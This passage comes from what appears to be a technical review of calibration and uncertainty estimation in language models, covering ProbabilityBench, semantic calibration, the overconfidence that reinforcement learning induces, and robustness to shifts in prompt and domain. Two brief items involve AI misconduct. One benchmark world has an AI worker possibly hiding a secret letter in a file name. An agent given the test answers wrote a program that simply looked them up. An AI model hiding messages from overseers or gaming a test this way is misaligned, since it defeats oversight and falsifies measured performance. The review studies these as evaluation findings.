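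The study also raises a problem for the comparison with TriviaQA in the Wikipedia experiment. Staliūnaitė and colleagues state that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, but their accuracy figures imply that nearly half were labelled ambiguous. Qwen3 14B was right on 75.9% of the questions labelled unambiguous, 67.5% of those labelled ambiguous and 71.9% overall. A language model assigned these labels, so the true share is uncertain.

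The experiment assigns the reference answer a probability of 1 even if other answers are also valid, and the lower limit on the gap follows from that assumption alone. A model that splits its probability between two valid answers therefore has both high entropy and a large recorded gap. As a result, ambiguous questions in the comparison set would not necessarily lower the concordance, and some of the agreement on TriviaQA may come from how the test defines the gap.

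Tang and colleagues add that an ambiguous question may not be ambiguous for a particular model. A model with information about only the 2016 *Jungle Book* can give only one answer, so its low entropy accurately reflects the answers available to it. Their method, CircleClar, has a model generate answers, write a more specific question for each and then answer those questions. It keeps the answers that the model reliably gives again. Counting these answers detected ambiguity for a given model better than the other methods tested, and most older ambiguity scores performed close to chance. But the method would also keep a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

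### Simulated worlds with exact probabilities

On real questions, P is always an estimate. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this by inventing the worlds that the questions are about. A program draws all the facts of a case from a known distribution, and a fixed rule decides the outcome. A memo then tells the model some of the facts. The exact probability of the outcome is

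p = (total probability of the cases that fit the memo and have the outcome) / (total probability of the cases that fit the memo).

Each memo comes from a template that states every visible fact in a fixed phrase and reveals nothing else, so turning the facts into text doesn't change p.

In one world, a committee accepts or rejects papers. It rates eight qualities from 0 to 2 and multiplies each rating by a weight that depends on the type of paper. It adds a bonus for some combinations of high ratings, then a random adjustment that is not disclosed in any memo. It accepts the paper if the total is at least 11.5 and the argument has no serious flaw.

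One memo describes a theoretical paper that gets 4.0 points for its sound argument, 3.6 for strong evidence, 2.2 for clear writing, 0.8 for reproducibility, and 0.7 each for robustness and comparisons with earlier work. Its modest novelty and narrow interest add no points, and it gets no bonus, so the total is 12.0. The adjustment is a whole number, so the committee rejects the paper only if the adjustment is negative. The probability of that is 0.14, so the correct forecast of acceptance is 0.86.

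This number applies to the memo, not the paper. If the memo left out the sentence about novelty, the paper might be more original than it is. Averaging over the three possible ratings gives a probability of 0.93.

The penalty for a forecast q is the KL divergence of q from p, which is the part of the expected log loss that a better forecast could avoid. The table compares this penalty with the log loss from a single observed outcome.

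| Forecast of acceptance | KL penalty | Log loss if accepted | Log loss if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.241 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 0.28 |

The committee accepts the paper 86% of the time. When it does, an ordinary test gives an overconfident forecast of 0.99 a better score than the correct forecast of 0.86. These misleading scores average out over many cases, but the KL penalty avoids them without averaging.

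The other two worlds concern credit risk and covert messages. In the covert-messages world, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter in a file's name, and the model has to estimate the probability that the worker did so. Each world has three versions that hide progressively more facts.

### How 16 models did

The main comparison used the middle version of each world. It tested eight generative models and eight decision models, which return a probability instead of writing text. Every prompt contained 25 memos with their outcomes but not their probabilities, and each model forecast 900 new cases per world.

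GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average penalty in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Dai and colleagues also compared quality with price. In 14 combinations of model and world, no cheaper model matched the model's quality. Ten of the 14 involved decision models. Perplexity Decider was the cheapest model in every world.

The ranking depends partly on how the researchers handled extreme forecasts. They raised forecasts below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered those above 0.999 to 0.999, because a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can receive an infinite penalty. This changed 1,149 of the 42,300 forecasts, including 731 from DeepSeek V4 Flash. A different limit would change that model's average.

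Another experiment varied the number of solved examples given to two models. On the peer review questions, going from no examples to 50 lowered the penalty of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but raised the penalty of GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, from 0.199 to 0.411 nats.

A forecaster that ignores the memo provides a baseline for these figures. The committee accepts 24.1% of papers overall, so forecasting 24.1% every time is perfectly calibrated. However, the average penalty for doing so is the mutual information between memo and outcome, because the forecaster does not use any of the information in the memo. Calculated from the published entropies, this penalty is 0.36 nats in peer review, 0.47 in the covert world and 0.30 in credit risk. With 50 examples, Luna's forecasts in peer review were therefore worse than repeating the acceptance rate, although its results varied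 considerably between runs.

### Multicalibration and its estimator

Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that the constant forecast fails. It demands calibration within every group on a chosen list, such as theoretical papers or papers of narrow interest. About 15% of papers have a serious flaw and are never accepted, so a forecast of 24.1% is far too high for them. Dai and colleagues measure the largest violation,

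MC = max |average of I(G, B) × (p − q)|, over all groups G and bins B,

where I(G, B) is 1 if a case is in group G and its forecast is in bin B, and 0 otherwise. For the flawed papers, the violation is 0.15 × 0.241 = 0.036. A small KL penalty guarantees a small MC, since MC cannot exceed the square root of half the penalty. The reverse does not hold, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group.

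On real data, evaluators don't know p, so the standard estimator uses the observed outcomes, which are 0 or 1. When Dai and colleagues applied it to the true probabilities, it gave a positive error at every sample size they tried, although the correct value is zero. The error comes from chance variation in the outcomes. Suppose 20 groups each contain 100 cases with a true probability of 0.5, and the forecast is always 0.5. The share of positive outcomes in a group will typically differ from 50% by about four percentage points, and the largest of the 20 differences will be about 11 points. The estimator uses absolute values, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel.

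The same thing happens to the ECE, which also adds up absolute differences. With ten bins of 100 answers each and true probabilities near 0.5, a perfect forecaster would have a measured ECE of about 0.04. An evaluator therefore has to compare a measured calibration error with what a perfect forecaster would get from a sample of the same size.

Scoring by outcomes can also reward a program for looking up the answers, and exact probabilities can reveal this. In one experiment, an agent wrote a program to predict the outcomes and, in one condition, was given the test answers. In one credit-risk run, its program got every test case right by looking up the answers. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% achievable with the best possible use of the memos.

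### From simulated outcomes to free-form answers

The calibration findings apply to free-form answers with little adjustment, because once a correctness function labels an answer, the outcome is binary and a confidence in that answer is a forecast of that outcome. Labelling introduces its own errors, in addition to the sampling error that ProbabilityBench isolates.

The results for the models are harder to apply to other uncertainty measures. The benchmark evaluates the probabilities that models state for two fixed outcomes, with no paraphrases to group and no samples to compare, so it provides no evidence about semantic entropy or graph scores.

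The models also have to infer the rules of an invented committee from 25 decisions, which is different from recalling a fact, and their knowledge of real conferences may mislead them. Even an ideal learner couldn't work out all the weights from so few cases, so it would still incur some penalty. Dai and colleagues do not report what an ideal learner would score with the same examples, so readers cannot tell how much of a penalty of 0.2 nats comes from poor judgement and how much from lack of evidence.

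A test for free-form answers could borrow from CapBencher, a benchmark that Dai and colleagues cite. CapBencher picks one of several valid answers at random and records it as the official one. If a question had four valid answers and the model were told that each was equally likely to be picked, the correct probability of each would be 0.25 and the correct semantic entropy would be 1.39 nats. Researchers could then compare the model's stated confidence and its sampled answers with these exact values.

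## When sampled answers are calibrated and what breaks it

Testing whether a model's sampled answers are calibrated requires only questions with reference answers, whereas testing its whole answer distribution requires known answer probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the simpler test on several dozen models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and proposed an explanation for the results.

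A model's semantic confidence on a question can be measured by sampling 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouping those with the same meaning into semantic classes. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest class. For example, if 30 of 50 answers about Australia's capital mean Canberra, the confidence is 0.6. The model counts as right if the largest class matches the reference answer. A model is semantically calibrated on a dataset if its accuracy equals its confidence at every confidence level, so it is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.6.

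One minus this confidence is the zero-one Bayes risk over meanings, and semantic calibration means that this risk matches the actual error rate.

### A correction that would lower the training loss

Developers train a base model to minimise log loss on the next token, and this loss does not refer to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the model becomes calibrated anyway, because if it were miscalibrated, there would be an easy way to lower its loss.

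Suppose that on some group of questions the largest class has a share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording in that class by 0.64 and then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. The class would drop to 60%, and the other answers would rise from 30% to 40%. When the largest class is right, the log loss goes up by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss goes down by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. The average saving is

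0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023 nats per question.

For a confidence c, an accuracy a and a multiplier e^τ, the average change in loss is

−aτ + ln(1 − c + c e^τ).

This curve bends upward everywhere, and its slope at τ = 0 is c − a. So every correction raises the loss if c equals a, and otherwise some correction lowers it.

A bound in the paper implies that the best correction lowers the loss by at least 2e² nats per question, where e is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. That is 0.02 nats for a gap of 0.10 but only about 0.002 for a gap of 0.03. Removing the last few points of miscalibration therefore lowers the loss very little, and training may leave them in place.

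A language model also has to apply the correction one token at a time, before the answer is complete. Suppose its first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "Sydney" with 0.1 and "The" with 0.5, and that answers starting with "The" end up meaning Canberra 60% of the time. Canberra's total share is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. To reduce it to 0.6, the model multiplies each token's probability by

1 + (e^τ − 1) g,

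where g is the probability that the finished answer will belong to the largest class if the model writes that token. The multipliers are 0.64 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0.79 for "The", and after rescaling the probabilities are 0.34, 0.13 and 0.52. Applying the same rule to the tokens after "The" brings Canberra's share to exactly 0.6. To do this, the model must be able to predict where an answer that starts with "The" is heading. It doesn't need to know whether Canberra is correct.

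### Which steps are proved

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss | Proved |
| Training a base model leaves no easily learned correction that would lower the loss | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict the class of its own answer | Proof that a small circuit can compute the correction from such predictions, but not that training would find it |
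| Base models that can predict their answer distribution from the question alone are calibrated | Experiment |

The assumption about training rests on a weaker result from Błasiok and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves almost nothing to gain from corrections that small networks can represent. Real training only approximates that minimum. The assumption also has to hold separately for each kind of question, even though trivia and school mathematics make up a small part of the training text. Otherwise a model could be overconfident on one kind and underconfident on another, even though no correction that treats them alike would reduce the loss.

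*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument with a single correction, which rescales every response probability above one threshold. If that rescaling would lower the loss, the model is not at a local minimum. The resulting guarantee is weaker than a low calibration error because it covers only one threshold.

Nakkiran and colleagues also use the argument to explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise, so their models may not be near the minimum loss.

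### Calibration by model and answer style

The experiments covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions. Post-training here means any training after the base stage, such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on example conversations. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models).

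Each prompt contained five solved examples that showed the model which style of answer to give. The styles were a word or phrase, a sentence, and, on the two mathematics sets only, written reasoning followed by the answer. There were more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and style. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters sorted the non-mathematical answers into classes. The error in the table is a smoothed version of the ECE.

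| Version and style | Result across models | Errors of Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or sentence | Nearly all calibrated, on all four datasets | 0.02–0.03 |
| Base, written reasoning | Underconfident | 0.20–0.23 |
| Post-trained, all three styles | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident | 0.10–0.95 |

Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Their calibration error did not depend on their accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration was about as good for full sentences as for single words, even though sentences allow many more wordings. We would expect this if the model predicts the meaning of its answer before choosing the phrasing.

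A calibration error of 0.95 is suspicious because it can arise only if the samples nearly always agree and are nearly always wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues note that Qwen models sometimes reasoned even when told to answer in one word, and that they discarded only responses that looked too long. Some of this error may therefore come from extracting the wrong text as the answer.

They also tested the proposed condition directly. For each combination of five Qwen2.5 base models and all three styles on GSM8K, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model, to output the final answer straight from the question with the same frequencies as the original model's samples. They then measured the KL divergence between the two answer distributions. Combinations of model and style with a small divergence also had a small calibration error.

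The 15 results are weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because most of the large gaps come from written reasoning and most of the small ones from direct answers. Any other difference between these styles could produce the same pattern. The most informative exception is the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, which had both a large gap and a large calibration error when it answered in sentences without reasoning first.

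### What reinforcement learning changes

Researchers first saw post-training harm calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence is the probability it gives to one token, such as "B". Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger base models were better calibrated on such questions, and that training on human preferences harmed calibration. Histograms in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints, show a well-calibrated model before reinforcement learning and a worse-calibrated one afterward.

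A simple calculation shows why a reward for correct answers has this effect. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes answer A right 60% of the time and answer B right 40% of the time. If the model gives A with probability q and earns 1 point for a correct answer, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. Log loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. The reward thus favours a model that always answers A, with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. It has the same flaw as the absolute error.

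Many training methods limit overconfidence by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is 0.1 points per nat of KL divergence and the model starts at q = 0.6, the best value of q is 0.92 instead of 1. How overconfident a model becomes therefore depends on the details of its training.

The best evidence that the type of loss matters comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who compared three versions of Mistral 7B. They tested the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The first two use log loss and were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was clearly miscalibrated. In the abstract of their 2025 version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, but in the ICLR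 2026 abstract they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison fits the narrower claim better.

Later experiments had similar results, although they measured other kinds of confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared fine-tuning on examples with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Confidence was the probability of the final answer token. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while fine-tuning on examples gave much better calibration. The models seldom produced responses with moderate confidence, so GRPO had few of them to reinforce.

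In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training of Qwen3 8B raised a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from a mathematics competition. The model had already gone through post-training, so the increase reflects only the effect of further reinforcement learning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to counter this effect by also rewarding correct samples for agreeing with each other and incorrect ones for disagreeing.

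Rewards may not be the only cause of lost calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. Experiments by Wang and Holmes suggested that changes in phrasing can also look like a loss of calibration.

### What written reasoning changes

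A model can predict which city it will name before it answers "What is the capital of Australia?" in a sentence. When it starts a page of algebra, however, it usually cannot predict the final number, so it cannot work out g for its first tokens. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect calibration in such cases.

The argument does not determine the direction of the errors. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. If 60% of the sampled solutions to each problem reach the right number and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the largest class is almost always right, so accuracy is near 100% while confidence is 60%. Correcting this would reduce the loss by up to −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats per problem, more than 20 times the reduction in the earlier example. Base models still don't make this correction, which suggests that whether a model learns a correction depends more on how easy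 it is to learn than on how much it would reduce the loss.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found a related failure in long texts. They compared a model's entropy per token on its own text with its log loss per token on human text. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated. In base models from four families, entropy was too high and rose as the text grew longer, because each odd token made the next ones less predictable. Larger models were hardly better on stories and encyclopedia articles. At the rate measured for newer model families, a model would need to be about 50 million times as large to cut the error to a tenth.

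In this case too, a correction would lower the loss. It raises the probability of every complete text to the same power and rescales, but the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that a more practical correction could remove the excess entropy without raising the log loss, given a good predictor of the entropy of the text still to come. This resembles the condition in Nakkiran and colleagues, since both corrections depend on predicting what the model will write later. Excess entropy may also contribute to the scattered answers of base models that reason, though neither paper tests this.

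Instruction tuning reduced the entropy but raised the log loss, and the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, so reasoning after post-training can produce calibration errors in either direction.

A controlled experiment by Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, suggests one source of overconfidence. Two post-trained Qwen3 models answered the same problems with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were identical. For a problem with n wrong samples, of which n_a give the wrong answer a, Althoubi computed the probability that two different wrong samples agree:

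C = Σ n_a (n_a − 1) / [n (n − 1)].

If six wrong samples split 3, 2 and 1 over three answers, C is 0.27. If they split 5 and 1 over two answers, C is 0.67, and the most common wrong answer is more likely to win the vote with a high share.

| Problems, Qwen3 32B | C without reasoning | C with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
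| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |

C rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning leaves wrong answers on fewer, harder problems, which could explain the rise. But C still rose in all nine combinations that had enough problems where both modes made at least two errors.

This does not show that reasoning makes confidence less accurate overall. The share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, so high confidence was also justified more often. Althoubi did not measure calibration, and sampled at temperature 0.6, which concentrates answers with or without reasoning.

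### Does agreement stay calibrated after post-training?

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They sampled ten long answers to each science or mathematics question from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They report that agreement between final answers was well calibrated, but P(True), stated confidence and claim-conditioned probability were not. They describe the work by Nakkiran and colleagues as limited to short answers, but it also tested written reasoning and found poor calibration there.

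Part of the conflict comes from different definitions. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately. If nine of ten responses call an option incorrect, that judgement has a confidence of 0.9. With four options, "incorrect" is right for three of them, so this is easier than finding the answer. Their arithmetic questions are closer to the earlier test because the models had to produce a number.

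The main summary statistic, the correlation between the confidence at the middle of each bin and the accuracy in that bin, is also too lenient. If the bins are centred on 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 and accuracy is exactly 20 points lower in each, the correlation is still 1. The paper also includes calibration plots and ECE values, but a high correlation alone shows only that more agreement goes with higher accuracy, which could be true of a post-trained model whose confidence is always too high.

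Calibration error is also more likely to be low on easy questions. If a model's samples always agree, its calibration error is one minus its accuracy, which is only 0.05 when the model is right on 95% of questions.

Althoubi cites a less favourable result from Ding (2026). On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. If agreement were calibrated, at most 20% would have been wrong. The 48% figure is somewhat uncertain because students on a graduate course submitted the runs without recording the model version. Shuffling the answer options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement seems to reflect an option's position rather than its content.

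Müller and colleagues also found large differences between developers when they used the probability of the option label as the confidence. Instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one label in most model families, but not in Mistral's. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one label, while Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 largely kept the calibration of base models or improved on it. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not check because the developers have not disclosed their methods. Post-training therefore removes the reason to expect calibration, though a particular model may still be calibrated.

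### What a calibrated share leaves open

Calibration is an average over a dataset, so it does not imply multicalibration, which is calibration within each of many subgroups. If half the questions are about geography and half about history, a model with 70% confidence in every answer is calibrated overall when it gets 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the history questions right. Calibration also limits how common repeated errors can be, but it does not identify which answers are wrong. Among a calibrated model's answers with 98% confidence, one in 50 is wrong, and the confidence score does not distinguish it from the other 49.

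The result covers only the largest class. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same confidence, 0.6, as shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats for the first set and 0.95 for the second. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect all the shares to be calibrated at once, because that would require too many corrections for a model to learn. Their findings therefore do not show that a base model's semantic entropy is right.

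Measured confidence also depends on how answers are mapped to classes. If the classifier treats the two wordings for Canberra as different answers, the confidence drops from 0.6 to 0.4, although the leading answer is still Canberra. Small samples can raise measured confidence. If ten answers are equally likely, the largest share among 50 samples averages about 0.17 instead of 0.10, so a perfectly calibrated model would look slightly overconfident on very hard questions.

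The argument also applies only at temperature 1, where the model samples from the distribution that training fitted. A lower temperature raises the share of samples that give the most common answer without making that answer more accurate. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of a fixed temperature chosen by rule of thumb, and instead adjust the temperature to improve calibration (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*).

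Even at temperature 1, sampled answers are calibrated only if the training text resembles the questions and their correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The training loss rewards a base model for repeating a false belief as often as people do.

Most people use post-trained models, and many of these reason before they answer. To stay within the conditions where calibration was reliable, a developer would have to use a base model, have it answer immediately and draw dozens of samples per question. On mathematics, this would mean losing the accuracy that written reasoning adds.

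## Whether calibration survives a change of prompt, domain or model

Developers usually set a threshold or fit a calibration curve on one set of questions and then use it on others. Suppose an uncertainty score is 0.2 for every right answer and 0.4 for every wrong answer in domain A, but 0.5 and 0.7 in domain B. The AUROC is 1 in each domain. If all four groups of answers are the same size, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the wrong answers in A score lower than the right answers in B. A threshold of 0.3 separates right from wrong answers perfectly in A but rejects every right answer in B.

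Pooling domains can also make a score look better than it is. If a score is 0.1 for every answer in a domain with 90% accuracy and 0.9 for every answer in an equally large domain with 10% accuracy, its AUROC is 0.5 within each domain but 0.90 for the pooled set.

An uncertainty measure can be stable across settings in its ranking, its threshold or its probabilities. The ranking is stable if wrong answers still tend to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones in the new setting. The threshold is stable if the answers it accepts have about the same error rate as before. In the example with A and B, the ranking is stable but the threshold is not. Probabilities are stable if 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right in every setting, which is multicalibration with the settings as groups. Even stable probabilities do not keep the error rate of accepted answers constant. If a system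 accepts answers with at least 80% confidence, calibration guarantees only that the error rate is at most 20%. The rate could be 5% in a domain where all the accepted answers have 95% confidence, and 20% in a domain where they all have 80%.

### Rewording the prompt

Whether a score should change with the wording of a prompt depends on what the score measures. Suppose one wording of the question about Australia's capital leads a model to answer Canberra with probability 0.9 and Sydney with probability 0.1, and another wording leads to 0.5 for each. The entropies of these answer distributions are 0.33 and 0.69 nats, so an entropy estimate that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one wording.

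Calculating a single entropy for a question across different wordings requires a weight for each wording. With equal weights, the mixture gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, and its entropy is 0.61 nats. That is 0.10 nats more than the average entropy of the two wordings, and the difference is the mutual information between wording and answer. But if rewording the instructions causes a large change in the confidence that "Canberra" is correct, that is a fault, because the wording does not affect whether Canberra is the capital.

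In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a prompt changes the confidence that ten methods assign to the same answer, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They varied only the instruction, with ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured the standard deviation of the confidence across the instructions that produced the same answer. In a second test, they sampled ten answers at temperature 0.7 to measure how much confidence changed with the answer's meaning. Their sensitivity score compares the average difference in confidence between the most and least common answers with the average difference among wordings of the most common answer.

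The table gives averages over the models. The middle two columns are for SciQ, a set of school science questions. PopQA includes many questions about little-known people and works.

| Method | Standard deviation across instructions | Sensitivity to the answer | ECE on SciQ | ECE on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Sequence probability after Platt scaling | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
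| P(True) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Stated confidence | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| P(IK) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The instruction made little difference on average, but a standard deviation of 0.06 across instructions can still move an answer's confidence across a threshold. If the confidences for an answer are normally distributed around 0.82, more than a third of the instructions would give it a confidence below a cut-off of 0.8.

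Low variation is weak evidence that a score is good, because any score confined to a narrow range varies little. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to correctness, preserves the order of the answers, so the AUROC of sequence probability on SciQ is 0.68 with or without it. But it cuts variation across instructions from 0.06 to 0.01 and sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04. Variation and sensitivity therefore can't fairly compare scores that use different parts of the scale.

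A sensitivity of zero can also be correct. P(IK) is computed from the question alone and estimates the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. That share is the same whichever answer the model gives. This insensitivity, which Xia and colleagues count as a weakness, is a problem for choosing between candidate answers but not for predicting how well the model will do on the question.

Their test leaves out scores based on agreement between samples. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, studied these scores by sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question, which estimates the entropy of a mixture like the one above. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.756 when all six answers came from one paraphrase and 0.803 when each came from a different one. Twelve answers to a single paraphrase gave 0.801, so varying the wording helped about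 as much as doubling the sample. On a set of search queries, using six paraphrases raised the AUROC less, from 0.602 to 0.620.

The paper calls these improvements in calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. The paper also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using the variance of 12 answers as the score. Spreading the answers over six paraphrases instead of one raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model and from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat model. The chat model's answers also varied more with the wording, which suggests that post-training increased its sensitivity to phrasing, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models, released in 2023.

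### Changing the subject

Changing the subject of the questions can worsen calibration far more than changing the instruction. In the table above, stated confidence barely changes with the instruction, but its ECE is 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. Sequence probability ranks answers better on PopQA than on SciQ (AUROC of 0.84 against 0.68), but its ECE is nearly five times as large on PopQA.

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared domains using quantities that a model is unlikely to have memorised. They computed 178 averages and proportions from databases of jobs, company finance and health, often for groups defined by random combinations of conditions. One example is the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models had to give a probability distribution for each value, such as a normal distribution with a mean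 and standard deviation.

The distributions tended to be too wide for jobs and too narrow for finance and health. In finance, even the best models needed about 2.5 to 3 standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated normal distribution needs 1.28. Doubling all the standard deviations would improve the finance forecasts but worsen the jobs forecasts, so no single correction would fix both. Larger standard deviations predicted larger errors well in health, but not reliably in finance or jobs.

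Renda and colleagues found that changing the temperature, the system prompt or the method of asking for the distribution made no important difference for the two models they tested in this way. They also report a proper score for each domain, divided by the score of an estimate from five data points. The ratio for o4-mini was 2.42 for jobs, 1.17 for health and 1.01 for finance. The higher ratio for jobs doesn't establish that calibration was worst there, because the score also reflects accuracy, and five salaries may give a more precise estimate of an average than five companies' funding totals do.

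In these experiments, the correct uncertainty could differ between subjects. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, instead used the same numbers to describe different subjects: floods, cancer, an allergic reaction, a bet, a restaurant or a sighting of the northern lights. They gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates and asked for one of seven phrases for the likelihood of an event, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty of the estimate. The task was to describe the numbers, so the phrases should not have changed with the subject.

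For most models the choice of phrase depended on the story, though no story consistently made them better or worse. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected by the story and gave identical answers whenever the prompt was repeated, yet it scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and only 0.37 for uncertainty. This score, which the paper calls calibration, measures whether stronger phrases go with larger numbers, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused, and does not compare confidence with how often events happened.

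The low score for uncertainty depends partly on how Cerda-Mardini and colleagues defined uncertainty. They ranked the simulated distributions by k, roughly the number of observations each is equivalent to. A distribution with k = 50 and its peak at 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.035, while one with k = 150 and its peak at 0.55 has a standard deviation of 0.040. The first is therefore more uncertain by k but less uncertain by standard deviation, and the prompt did not specify which measure to use. When the researchers ranked the distributions by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

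### Carrying over a threshold

A change of subject often changes the length of the answers, which can make a threshold useless even if the model's confidence in each token stays the same. In the long-form science benchmark by Müller and colleagues, the average response ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on graduate science questions. One of the methods they tested, claim-conditioned probability, multiplies a confidence for each token, and in the benchmark the products shrank toward zero. If every token had a confidence of 0.999, the product would be 0.75 for the shorter length and 0.09 for the longer one. A threshold of 0.5 would then accept arithmetic answers of average length and reject science answers of average length, whether or not they were correct.

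Scoring single claims avoids this problem but can introduce others. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and texts about science and geography, then split each text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. One score takes an entailment model's probability that another response to the same prompt supports the claim, and averages it over ten such responses. A value of 0.5 therefore means about the same for short and long texts.

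Another score, PageRank, is how often a random walk would visit a claim in a network that links each claim to the responses that support it. The visit probabilities of all the claims and responses add up to 1, so the average is 0.025 in a network of 40 claims and responses and 0.01 in one of 100. A fixed threshold would therefore reject more claims from longer texts. PageRank was among the best scores by AUROC, but its ECE was consistently above 0.6.

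Even a score with a consistent scale can become less informative in a new domain. The table gives the AUROC of the entailment score and the share of claims that were correct.

| Model | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Correct, biographies | Correct, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.671 | 72% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.669 | 73% | 69% |
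| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.718 | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.703 | 79% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.672 | 69% | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same accuracy in both domains, but the AUROC fell by 0.12. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop.

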